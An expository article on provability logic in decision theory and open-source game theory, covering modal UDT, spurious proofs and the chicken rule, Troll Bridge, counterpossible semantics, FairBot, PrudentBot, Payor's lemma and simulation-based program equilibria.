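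GL also has no quantifiers, so it can't express "for every opponent". Barasz and colleagues describe an agent that cooperates only after proving that its opponent is unexploitable, meaning that the opponent never cooperates with a program that defects against it. This is a claim about infinitely many programs. In a logic with quantifiers, it matters whether a quantifier is inside or outside the box. For each number n, PA proves that n does not code a proof of ⊥, but PA does not prove that no number does.

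Vardanyan proved in 1986 that no reasonable axiom system can extend GL to cover such statements, because no program can list the quantified formulas that PA proves under every realisation. Borges and Joosten have since found a small fragment with only conjunction, ◇ and "for all" that is decidable and complete for arithmetic.

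## Agents that choose by proving what their actions lead to

One way to turn Dai's proposal into an algorithm is to have the agent search for proofs about its own output. Vladimir Slepnev did this in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, building on an idea of Vladimir Nesov's. The world is a program U that calls the agent, a program A, and returns a payoff. A has the source code of both. For each action a, A searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if A returns a, then U returns u". It then takes the action with the highest proved payoff.

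*Controlling constant programs* points out that an ordinary control problem comes with a formula for how the outcome depends on some variable. The program U has no variables to set, and its output is already determined, so the agent has to find how that output depends on its action by proving it.

In Newcomb's problem, U calls A twice. The first call is the prediction: U puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if A returns 1 (take that box alone) and leaves it empty if A returns 2 (take both). The second call is the actual choice, from which U works out what the agent collects. Both calls run the same program, so PA can prove two sentences from U's code without looking at how A works:

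- A = 1 → U = 1,000,000
- A = 2 → U = 1,000

If the agent finds these proofs and no others, it takes one box. Nobody has to tell it where its copies are in the world. If someone rewrote U to make the predictor's copy of A hard to recognise, the agent would still succeed as long as PA proves the new program equivalent to the old one.

### The choice between 5 and 10

PA may prove other payoffs too. If it proves that A does not take some action, it also proves, for every payoff, that taking the action leads to it, because the antecedent is false. A valid proof that works only because the agent does not take the action is called spurious.

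Spurious proofs can mislead an agent even in a trivial problem. Suppose the agent can take either $5 or $10, and U returns the amount taken. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, analyses an agent with an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether PA proves a given sentence. No program can do this in general, but with the oracle the agent avoids searches that never finish. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that PA proves the action leads to. Suppose it checks a payoff of 5 first for taking $5, and a payoff of 0 first for taking $10.

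1. PA proves A = 5 → U = 5, from the code of U.
2. By P1, PA proves that this sentence is provable, and therefore that the agent records 5 for taking $5.
3. PA proves □(A = 5) → □(A ≠ 10), because the agent takes only one action.
4. PA proves □(A = 5) → □(A = 10 → U = 0), because a false antecedent implies anything.
5. PA proves that if □(A = 5), the agent records 0 for taking $10, since 0 is the first payoff it asks about.
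6. PA proves □(A = 5) → A = 5, because the agent prefers 5 to 0.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A = 5.

PA is sound, so the agent does take $5. It takes $5 because PA proves that taking $10 would yield nothing, and that statement is true only because the agent takes $5.

Lines 2 and 5 depend on the order of the search. If they held for every order, the same argument with the actions swapped would prove A = 10, and PA would be inconsistent. Benson-Tilsen worked out exactly which orders make the agent take the worse action. For each action, the agent records either the true payoff or the one it asks about first. If it recorded any other payoff, that payoff and the true one would together let PA prove that the agent does not take the action. PA would then prove every payoff for that action, so the agent would have recorded the first one it asked about. With two actions, and ignoring ties, the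 agent takes the worse one exactly when the worse action's true payoff and first-asked payoff both exceed the better action's first-asked payoff. In the example, the worse action's true and first-asked payoffs are both 5, and the agent asks about 0 first for the better action.

An agent that knows only its actions and the possible payoffs therefore has one safe strategy, which is to begin with the highest possible payoff for every action. If PA then proved A ≠ 10, the agent would record the highest payoff for taking $10 and take the $10, so PA would have proved something false.

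### Taking any action that PA rules out

Nesov found a fix that works on the same principle, and Slepnev published it in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). UDT stands for updateless decision theory. The agent follows three steps.

1. If PA proves A ≠ a for some action a, return a.
2. Otherwise, find for each action a payoff u such that PA proves A = a → U = u. If some action has none, give up.
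3. Return the action with the highest payoff found.

The first step is known as the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe". In Newcomb's problem, if PA proved A ≠ 1, the agent would return 1, so PA would have proved a falsehood. PA is sound, so this cannot happen. PA also cannot prove a wrong payoff for taking one box, such as A = 1 → U = 42, because it proves A = 1 → U = 1,000,000, and the two together imply A ≠ 1. The same argument applies to taking both boxes, so each action has exactly one provable payoff, and the agent takes one box. The argument also works for the Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical copy, where the agent cooperates.

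The argument works with a weaker assumption than soundness. Suppose the agent checks action 1 first. If PA proved A ≠ 1, it would also prove that this proof exists and that the agent therefore returns 1, so PA would be inconsistent. If PA proved A ≠ 2, the same reasoning would make PA+1 inconsistent, because PA+1 proves that the agent gets past the check on action 1. So PA+2, which proves that PA+1 is consistent, proves that the agent takes one box. PA cannot prove this, since it would then also prove A ≠ 2.

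The agent needs an oracle because it can go on to step 2 only once it knows that PA has no proof of A ≠ a, and an unlimited search for a nonexistent proof never ends. Slepnev's earlier agent needed no oracle because it considered only proofs up to some length. This guarantees that it stops, but a programmer has to pick the limit, and the code of U doesn't determine it. Dropping the limit and acting on the first proofs found is no better, because some of them may be spurious.

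An agent with a limit is an ordinary program that halts, so PA proves what it does, if only by tracing every step of its run. Spurious proofs about the agent therefore always exist, and it is safe only if they are too long for it to find. If it uses the chicken rule, it must also allow longer proofs in step 1 than in step 2, because two short proofs that an action gives conflicting payoffs combine into a slightly longer proof that the agent does not take that action. These details disappear with an oracle, since determinism is then, as Slepnev put it, "just out of the formal system's reach".

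Benson-Tilsen had reservations about the chicken rule. It makes an agent deliberately sabotage its knowledge of itself, and the agent might delete the rule if it could edit its own code. The rule also doesn't carry over neatly to agents that use probabilities. The obvious version for them is to take any action that has probability zero, but in one framework this may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal. Still, Benson-Tilsen's theorem is some evidence that an agent that knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs needs something similar. Slepnev raised a separate worry about step 2. In games between players who are not symmetric, some actions often have no provable payoff, and then the agent gives up.

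### Updateless decision theory in modal logic

*A primer on provability logic* mentions that Slepnev later suggested restating the oracle agent in provability logic. Let aᵢ stand for "the agent takes action i" and uⱼ for "outcome j occurs", with outcome 1 the best. U can run the agent, so the aᵢ may appear anywhere in the formulas for outcomes. The agent cannot run U, because U would call the agent and neither would ever finish. The agent can only prove things about U, so the uⱼ appear in its formulas only inside boxes.

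In a simple example, the universe pays $10 if the agent takes action 1 and $5 otherwise. The agent takes action 1 if and only if PA proves that doing so pays $10. If a stands for "the agent takes action 1", u for "the universe pays $10", and □ for provability in PA, the equations are a ↔ □(a → u) and u ↔ a. Combining them gives a ↔ □(a → a). Since a → a is a tautology, PA proves it, so a is equivalent to ⊤. The agent therefore takes action 1, and PA proves that it does.

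With more actions and outcomes, the agent considers the outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks each action in turn and takes the first one for which PA proves that the action leads to that outcome. If it finds no such proof for any outcome, it takes action 1. This is modal updateless decision theory, or modal UDT. It has no chicken rule, because it already searches in the safe order that Benson-Tilsen identified. By the fixed-point theorem, its equations have essentially one solution, which the level-by-level method computes.

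A decision problem is fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's action and not on the code that chose it. Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense. Formally, GL must prove that any two agents taking the same action get the same outcome. For every fair problem, there is a true sentence φ such that modal UDT gets the best outcome that any action leads to if it searches for proofs in PA + φ.

The proof takes φ to be the table itself. PA + φ then proves that the best action leads to the best outcome, so the agent never accepts a worse one. Nor can it stop earlier, after finding a proof that some action leads to an outcome better than any in the table. If it did, it would take that action and, because PA + φ is sound, get the better outcome, which contradicts the table.

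This result is rather weak on its own, because whoever supplies φ already has the answer. But the table can be written as a letterless sentence, and for every true letterless sentence there is some n such that PA+n proves it. So for each fair problem, a strong enough consistency axiom can replace the table, though the strength needed depends on the problem. According to *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, modal UDT also does at least as well on a fair problem as any chosen rival, provided its proof system can prove which action the rival takes and what outcome follows.

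These theorems compare one agent with another. *Third-person counterfactuals* distinguishes this from the comparison the agent itself makes. Modal UDT decides by considering what would follow if it took a different action, while the optimality theorem is about whether a different agent would have done better. The second question is easy to state for a fair problem, because another program can actually take the other action.

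No single proof system is strong enough for every fair problem. For any modal decision theory, one can construct an "evil" problem whose outcomes depend on what the theory does on that same problem. The fixed-point theorem makes this self-reference possible. An agent gets the second-best outcome if it takes the same action as the theory, and the best outcome if it takes a different one. The problem is fair because the theory's action on it is a fixed fact, so an agent's outcome depends only on which action the agent takes. The theory itself always gets the second-best outcome, while a program that takes a different action without any reasoning gets the best.

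With two actions, modal UDT facing its own evil problem takes action 1 at level 0, action 2 at level 1, and action 1 at every level from 2 on. So it takes action 1, but only PA+2 and stronger theories prove this. A version of modal UDT that searches for proofs in PA+2 can therefore prove that action 2 leads to the best outcome, and it takes that action. That version also has an evil problem of its own.

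It is debatable whether losing on an evil problem counts against a decision theory. The problem contains a question slightly too hard for the agent's proof system, and the agent would do as well as its rival if it were given the answer. This suggests that the agent loses because it lacks information, rather than because it weighs its options badly.

### Troll Bridge

A problem due to Sam Eisenstat raises a more serious doubt. An agent can cross a bridge, which normally has a utility of 10, or go through a stream, which has a utility of 0. A troll under the bridge blows it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason, and the utility is then −10. In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. PA is consistent, so crossing is safe.

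Suppose the agent is modal UDT. It checks the payoffs 10, 0 and −10 in that order, and for each payoff it considers crossing before not crossing. C stands for "the agent crosses". The following argument can be carried out in PA.

1. Assume that PA proves C → U = −10, and that the agent crosses.
2. PA proves that not crossing pays 0, so the agent's search never gets down to −10. The agent must have crossed because PA proves C → U = 10 or C → U = 0.
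3. Either of these conflicts with C → U = −10, so PA proves ¬C.
4. From ¬C, PA also proves C → U = 10, which is the first thing the agent looks for. PA can verify that the agent finds this proof and crosses, so PA proves C.
5. PA proves both C and ¬C, so it is inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge, and U = −10.
6. This establishes □(C → U = −10) → (C → U = −10).
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C → U = −10.

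The agent can't also have a proof that crossing has higher utility, since by lines 3 and 4 PA would then be inconsistent. So it takes the stream. Calculating level by level gives the same result. The agent crosses only at level 0, so C is equivalent in PA to □⊥, the statement that PA is inconsistent.

An agent that acts only on proofs can defensibly stay off the bridge, because it has no proof that PA is consistent. But PA also proves that the bridge would have blown up if the agent had crossed, which is troubling because crossing a bridge cannot make arithmetic inconsistent. An agent that follows evidential decision theory makes a similar mistake when it avoids smoking in the lesion problem, where smoking is a sign of disease but not a cause of it. In both cases the agent adds the action to its existing beliefs and looks at what follows, so it treats the action as evidence about itself.

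The reasoning may be a mistake, though there is an argument for it. An agent that crosses only after proving the bridge safe would have to prove that PA is consistent, and a theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. On this view, PA's conclusion about crossing is sensible. But similar reasoning could go wrong in chess. A player has to work out what a move leads to before concluding that only a fool would play it. A player who starts by assuming that only a fool would play it may reject a good move just because they reject it.

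The drawback is clearer in a version with probabilities. This agent assigns probability 0 to anything PA refutes and 1 to anything it proves. Its chicken rule is to cross if it assigns probability 0 to crossing. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, staying off the bridge in a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Suppose PA proves that crossing pays −10, and the agent crosses anyway. Its expected payoff for crossing was −10, less than the 0 for staying off, so it must have crossed because of the chicken rule. The bridge therefore blows up. By Löb's theorem, PA again proves that crossing pays −10.

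Although this agent uses probabilities, it is certain that crossing would lead to an explosion. It therefore stays off the bridge even if it would lose only a millionth of a point by being blown up and gain 10 by crossing safely. An agent that learns from experience can also end up refusing to cross. It can cross safely many times, then stop for good when it finds the proof.

Changing the agent's tie-breaking rule blocks this proof, but one can then change the troll so that it blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses for any reason other than that crossing looked better. Dropping the chicken rule would allow the ordinary spurious proofs again, and these arise much more often than problems involving trolls.

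### Worlds in which the agent acts differently

Model theory, which studies the structures, called models, that make a set of axioms true, helps explain what goes wrong. Under the chicken rule, PA never refutes A = a for any action a, so PA stays consistent when A = a is added as an axiom. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every consistent first-order theory has a model, so for each action, PA has a model in which the agent takes that action. These models can serve as the worlds in which the agent chose differently.

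In the ordinary natural numbers, the agent takes only the action it really takes. Any model in which it takes another action must be nonstandard, meaning that it contains extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. An extra number can satisfy the formula for coding a proof even though no such proof exists. In many problems this doesn't affect the payoff, but in Troll Bridge it determines the payoff of crossing, because C is equivalent to □⊥. In every model where the agent crosses, some extra number codes a proof of a contradiction, so the bridge blows up.

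Nesov first thought that the chicken rule might solve the general problem of constructing counterfactual worlds, but soon found the result less interesting. One can get much the same effect by replacing every occurrence of the agent in U with an equivalent program whose output PA can't prove, though the hard part of the problem is finding all those occurrences.

Another idea is to judge counterfactuals by the lengths of proofs. A reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested calling A = a → U = u spurious if PA has a shorter proof of A ≠ a, or of U = u, than of the conditional itself. Slepnev answered that someone could lead the agent into traps based on Löb's theorem by tweaking the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. Whether the agent behaves well would then depend on details of the proof system that have nothing to do with the decision. Eisenstat's problem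 was originally a counterexample to proposals of this kind.

### Conditionals with impossible antecedents

In philosophy, a counterpossible is a statement about what would follow from something impossible. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* applies the term to decision procedures, because a deterministic procedure in a deterministic world selects exactly one action.

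In the standard semantics of Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if A were the case, B would be" is true when B holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which A holds. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, and the conditional is true whatever B is. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, illustrate the difficulty with the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle. "Had Hobbes succeeded, people would have been surprised" sounds true, and "Had Hobbes succeeded, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured" sounds false, but the standard semantics makes both true.

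Vacuism is the view that the standard semantics is right to count every conditional with an impossible antecedent as trivially true. According to Huang and Wen, Timothy Williamson defends it because it preserves a strong logic. If the laws of logic have no exceptions, we can always replace the consequent of a true conditional with anything that the consequent entails. Critics reply that mathematicians reason informatively from impossible assumptions whenever they prove something by contradiction, and that metaphysicians do so in thought experiments. They argue that if every such conditional is trivially true, we can't distinguish a serious hypothesis from an absurd one.

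The agents in this section use the "if" of classical logic, under which every conditional about an action the agent does not take is true. The truth of these conditionals can't tell an agent which action is best, but the agent can still compare actions because PA proves only some of them. A vacuist can therefore answer the objection that vacuism leaves an agent no way to choose by saying that good decisions depend on which conditionals the agent can prove, not on whether they are true. Troll Bridge is the difficulty for this reply, because there PA proves the wrong conditional and the agent acts on it.

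Non-vacuists hold that some counterpossibles are false. Daniel Nolan's version adds impossible worlds to the possible ones and requires that any possible world be more similar to ours than any impossible world, so conditionals with possible antecedents behave as before. Rohan French has brought the two views closer by showing that every theorem of vacuist logic becomes a theorem of non-vacuist logic under a translation that adds the premise that the antecedent is possible.

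Huang and Wen object that these approaches treat all impossibilities alike. Gold necessarily has atomic number 79, but if it had atomic number 50, it would presumably still be a metal. We reach that conclusion by ordinary reasoning, and an impossible world where logic fails gives no guarantee of it. Their system, SCP, therefore has three layers of worlds:

- metaphysically possible worlds;
- worlds that obey classical logic but violate a metaphysical necessity, such as one where gold has atomic number 50;
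- anti-logical worlds, where each formula is simply given a truth value, so that "P and Q" can be true while P is false.

A selection function picks out the worlds relevant to an antecedent, and the conditional is true if the consequent holds in all of them. For a logically possible antecedent, the function may select only worlds that obey classical logic, so all the usual inferences are valid. In SCP the function may also select no worlds, which makes the conditional vacuously true again. A stronger system, SCP1, rules this out. Huang and Wen prove that both systems are decidable and complete for their semantics.

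Suppose we apply SCP to a program A that takes $5 when it could have taken $10. The sentence "A takes $10" is not a contradiction in propositional logic, so, like "gold has atomic number 50", it can be true in a world of the middle layer. If that world keeps the code of U, the payoff is 10, which is the answer we want. But because A halts, its code and the laws of arithmetic together refute the sentence. A world that obeys classical logic and makes the sentence true must therefore drop part of the code or part of the arithmetic, and SCP does not specify which. An anti-logical world can keep both in full, but only because inference fails there. For example, "A takes $10" and "if A takes $10, U pays 10" can both be true in such a world while "U pays 10" is false.

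The answer thus depends on which worlds the selection function picks. In the logic of conditionals, whoever builds the model chooses that function, subject to a few constraints. An agent would have to compute it from source code, but neither SCP nor SCP1 includes a rule for doing so.

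## Programs that cooperate after proving things about each other

An agent can sometimes decide how to act toward another program by reading that program's code and looking for a proof of what it will do. The agent then doesn't need to ask what would have followed from an action it does not take. Two programs can cooperate this way in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, even if different people wrote them in different languages.

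In a program game, the players of an ordinary game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma each submit a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other programs' source code and outputs a move, and the players get the payoffs for those moves. The rules need a default move, such as defecting, for programs that never halt. A program equilibrium is a choice of programs in which no player could gain by submitting a different one.

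### Cooperating only with exact copies

R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 independently proposed a program that cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues call this program CliqueBot and recount that Howard wrote it in BASIC, while McAfee gave a formula in the language of recursion theory. The program can refer to its own code by the same trick that proves the diagonal lemma.

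Under the earlier payoffs, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 2 each. A player who submits any other program against CliqueBot faces defection and gets at most 1, so two CliqueBots are a program equilibrium. But two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, as *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out, so readable source code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

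In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz used programs of this kind to prove what game theorists call a folk theorem. He showed that, setting aside some complications about halting, program equilibria in any finite game can produce exactly those payoffs that the players could get by choosing their strategies independently and that give each player at least its minimax value. A player's minimax value is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that value is 1.

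These equilibria depend on every player submitting exactly the expected text. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the example of someone in another community writing a slightly different CliqueBot. The two versions defect on each other, although each would cooperate with a copy of itself. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to anticipate every one of them.

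If two programs each run the other to see what it does, neither ever finishes, because each run of one program starts a new run of the other.

### FairBot

Slepnev found a way around the regress, and Barasz and colleagues published it. A program called FairBot cooperates with an opponent if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and defects otherwise. Because PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, so it is unexploitable.

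Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this is less obvious. Let c be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". By the definition of the program, PA proves c ↔ □c. This is Henkin's equation, so PA proves c by Löb's theorem, even though the equation looks consistent with mutual defection as well.

The two programs don't have to be identical. Suppose two people write FairBot separately. Let A be the sentence "the first program cooperates with the second", and let B be the sentence "the second program cooperates with the first".

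1. □B → A and □A → B, from the two programs' definitions.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), from line 1.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of A ∧ B yields a proof of each part.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 2 and 3.
5. A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

The programs cooperate rather than defect because a proof triggers cooperation, while defection is the default. A program with the opposite rule cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent defects. If d stands for "this program defects against its copy", then d ↔ □d, so PA proves d, and the two copies defect.

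Two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different proof systems. One that searches for proofs in PA + □⊥ cooperates with one that searches in PA+1, although the first system has an axiom that PA is inconsistent and the second has an axiom that PA is consistent. The argument above requires only that both systems contain PA. However, the first FairBot can be exploited because its added axiom is false. It cooperates with an opponent that cooperates only if PA proves a contradiction, and that opponent defects because PA is consistent.

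FairBot as defined cannot be run, because it would have to detect when no proof exists. A runnable version searches only for proofs up to some length, and two such programs still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that cooperates with everyone, and so scores 2 when it could score 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues use an example to dispute the idea that this is decent behaviour. Someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect their friends. The virus could mutate and make its host ill enough for hospital, which might set off a full outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus is in CooperateBot's position, and nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by spreading it.

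Their PrudentBot therefore cooperates with an opponent only if two conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects.

The second condition excludes CooperateBot. PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot. The table shows the outcome of each pairing of the four programs, with C for cooperation, D for defection, and the row program's move first.

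| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, D |
| DefectBot | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| FairBot | C, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |
| PrudentBot | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |

If each program plays all four once, including a copy of itself, CooperateBot collects 4 points, DefectBot 6, FairBot 7 and PrudentBot 8.

We can calculate these entries with the level-by-level method for GL. For PrudentBot against CooperateBot, let p be "PrudentBot cooperates". The first condition holds trivially. The second requires a proof in PA+1 of the false statement that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot. PA+1 proves ⊥ exactly when PA proves ¬□⊥ → ⊥, which is equivalent to □⊥. So p ↔ □□⊥.

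| Level | □⊥ | p, which is □□⊥ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true |
| 1 | false | true |
| 2 | false | false |
| 3 | false | false |

PrudentBot therefore defects. Since p is false only from level 2 on, proving this takes PA+2.

We need three sentences to analyze PrudentBot against FairBot. Let p be "PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot", f be "FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot", and d be "FairBot cooperates with DefectBot". FairBot cooperates with DefectBot exactly when PA proves that DefectBot cooperates, which is false, so d ↔ □⊥. The other equations are f ↔ □p and p ↔ □f ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬d).

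| Level | d, which is □⊥ | ¬□⊥ → ¬d | f, which is □p | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | true |
| 1 | false | true | true | true |
| 2 | false | true | true | true |

Both f and p are true at every level, so the programs cooperate and PA proves that they do.

The second condition has to use PA+1. Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot means proving that a search for a proof fails, which PA never does. If PrudentBot searched only in PA, the last part of its equation would be □¬d. Because ¬d is false at level 0, □¬d is false from level 1 on, and so is p. Then f, which is □p, is false from level 2 on, so the two programs defect against each other. For the same reason, this weaker PrudentBot would also defect against a copy of itself. A system stronger than PA+1 would also work here, and Barasz and colleagues note that it lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs.

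### What modal agents cannot do

CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and PrudentBot are all modal agents. A modal agent chooses its move using a formula of GL. The letters in the formula stand for the opponent's moves against the agent itself and against a fixed list of simpler modal agents, and every letter occurs inside a box. Barasz and colleagues show that a modal agent treats two opponents alike if PA proves that they always act alike. CliqueBot cooperates with an exact copy of itself but defects against a reworded copy, so it is not a modal agent.

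PrudentBot needs some third party, such as DefectBot, as a test case to cooperate with FairBot without also cooperating with CooperateBot. Suppose a modal agent X checks only how its opponent treats X, and PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. PA can then prove that this proof exists, and hence that FairBot cooperates with X. PA also proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X, so X treats the two alike and cooperates with CooperateBot too.

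No program does best against every opponent. For any program X, someone can write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with everyone else. X then gets at most 1, while a differently written program that always defects gets 3. Modal agents can't single out X's code in this way, but they can defect because of how a program behaves. If two modal agents ever act differently against some modal agent, there is another modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. For example, TrollBot cooperates with a program only if PA proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot, so CooperateBot gets 2 against TrollBot and PrudentBot gets 1.

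An agent can also give up too quickly on an opponent that is slow to cooperate. Barasz and colleagues define a family of programs called WaitFairBot, one for each number K. Each behaves like FairBot except that it defects at levels 0 to K and cooperates later only if its opponent was already cooperating at level K. Through level K, it therefore behaves exactly like DefectBot. The behaviour of a modal agent that defects against DefectBot settles at some level, so if K is large enough, the agent is defecting at level K and WaitFairBot never starts to cooperate. CooperateBot always cooperates, so it achieves mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot.

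Even being unexploitable depends on which opponents are allowed. JustBot cooperates with a program if PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot, so it always makes the same move that FairBot would make against that program. No modal agent can exploit JustBot, but a program that cooperates with FairBot's exact code and defects against everything else will.

In practice PrudentBot may be good enough, since programs like TrollBot and JustBot are unlikely to arise except as counterexamples. In 2014 Barasz and colleagues left open whether there is any natural and non-trivial notion of optimality for modal agents. They also pointed out that in games with several attractive outcomes, the analogues of FairBot and PrudentBot only turn the game into a bargaining problem. For example, three programs that must agree on how to divide a prize gain little from being able to prove that agreement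 is possible.

### Payor's lemma and cooperation in groups

James Payor found a result related to Löb's theorem that also yields cooperation and has a much simpler proof. Payor's lemma states that if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

1. x → (□x → x), which is a tautology.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by P1 and P2.
3. □(□x → x) → x, the hypothesis.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), from line 4 by P1.
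6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

The proof uses neither the diagonal lemma nor P3. It therefore works in every normal modal logic, as *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* observes, whereas Löb's theorem needs further assumptions. Payor's lemma adds nothing in PA, since Löb's theorem gives line 6 directly from line 4.

Andrew Critch's *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* applies it to groups. For three agents, let A, B and C be the statements that the first, second and third agent cooperates, respectively, and let E be A ∧ B ∧ C, the statement that all three cooperate. Each agent has its own proof system containing PA, and □ₑφ means that all three systems prove φ. Each agent cooperates if its system proves □ₑE → E.

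Critch reads □ₑE → E as the claim that the group is trustworthy, meaning that it will cooperate if everyone verifies that it will. So each agent cooperates once it has verified that the group is trustworthy. If all three systems prove □ₑE → E, then all three agents cooperate, so E holds. This gives □ₑ(□ₑE → E) → E, the hypothesis of Payor's lemma with □ₑ as the box. P1 and P2 hold for □ₑ because they hold for each system separately, so the lemma applies, and everyone provably cooperates.

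Groups can also cooperate by Löb's theorem, but the argument then has to track what A's system proves about B's proofs about C, and so on. Critch counts about 6 lines of logic for the new approach, compared with about 18 for an approach that includes a proof of Löb's theorem.

A reader objected that an agent following Critch's rule would also cooperate if it found a proof that no proof of E exists, since □ₑE → E would then be trivially true. Cooperating for that reason seems self-destructive. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system never proves that something is unprovable, so the agent would never find such a proof. The problem might arise if □ meant something other than provability.

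With two players, the new rule defines the same program as FairBot. Suppose A cooperates exactly when PA proves that if A provably cooperates, then B cooperates, so that A ↔ □(□A → B). If □B holds, then □(□A → B) follows, and so does A. Conversely, A is equivalent to a boxed sentence, so P3 gives A → □A, and therefore A → □□A. Together with □(□A → B), this yields □B. So A ↔ □B, which is the definition of FairBot. The blog post *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* presented this program in March 2026 as a new kind of FairBot, and a follow-up in July was titled "My 'Payorian FairBot' was just the original FairBot".

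Payor's lemma therefore changes the reasoning more than the behaviour. In that post's Kripke-model argument, assuming that the program defects leads to a contradiction after two worlds, while the author's version of Löb's argument needed four. The two worlds can also be read naturally as one player imagining the other, who is imagining the first.

The more substantial hope is that Payor's lemma can be adapted to agents that are uncertain. According to *Comparing Payor & Löb*, cooperation based on Löb's theorem is fragile because it can depend on exactly how strong the agents' proof systems are, even when each agent is confident that all the systems are sound. PrudentBot, for example, needs PA+1. Löb's theorem also fits badly with probabilities, because someone can be confident that their belief about x is accurate without thinking x likely. Payor's lemma looks easier to adapt, though the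 post leaves open how to turn it into a general decision procedure.

### Running the opponent

Proofs about a large neural network may be impossible to find, even when the network is easy to run. Caspar Oesterheld showed in 2019 that programs can instead cooperate by simulating each other, if they randomise. The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates immediately with some small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result.

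When two such programs meet, one runs the other, which may run the first again, and so on. Each run has probability ε of ending this chain, so it ends with probability 1, after 1/ε runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and every earlier one copies that move, so both players cooperate.

This program is simple, but it sometimes cooperates with a defector. DefectBot gets 3 points against it with probability ε and 1 point otherwise, for an average of 1 + 2ε. This doesn't exceed the 2 points for mutual cooperation if ε is at most 1/2, so the pair remains an equilibrium for small ε.

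With three players, the chain becomes a tree. If each program runs both others with probability 1 − ε, each run leads to 2 − 2ε new ones on average, and for small ε the process may never end. Running only one opponent, chosen at random, avoids this but can leave a player without the information it needs. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which players 2 and 3 can each either give everyone 3 points or take 8 for themselves. Player 1 can only move 3 points from one of them to the other. If everyone cooperates, each gets 6. To deter player 2 from defecting, player 1 has to move 3 points from player 2 to player 3, and player 3 has to defect as well, which leaves player 2 with 5. But if player 1 runs only player 2's program and sees it defect, player 1 can't tell whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3.

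Their solution gives all the programs access to the same random sequence of numbers between 0 and 1.

1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. Call this count T.
2. If T is 0, it plays its opening move.
3. Otherwise it runs all the programs, including itself, on shortened copies of the sequence, with between 1 and T numbers removed from the front.
4. It treats the results as the history of a repeated game and chooses its move in response.

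Removing numbers lowers T, so the simulations nest at most T deep and must end. A simulated program cannot detect that it is in a simulation, just as players in a repeated game that may stop after any round don't know which round is the last. Since the programs have access to the whole history, player 1 can determine who defected first.

Cooper and colleagues prove that, with shared randomness, such programs can achieve any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than its minimax value, which is nearly everything in Tennenholtz's folk theorem. Without shared randomness, a similar construction still works if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, as in the example. For games in general, however, they show that simulation-based programs can't achieve the full folk theorem without shared randomness. They left open which equilibria these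 programs can achieve in that case.

### When different kinds of program cooperate

Players who choose different kinds of robust program might still fail to cooperate with each other. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) checked whether four kinds cooperate with each other: FairBot, PrudentBot, the ε-grounded FairBot, and CIMCIC, which Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell proposed. CIMCIC cooperates if PA proves that CIMCIC's cooperation implies its opponent's.

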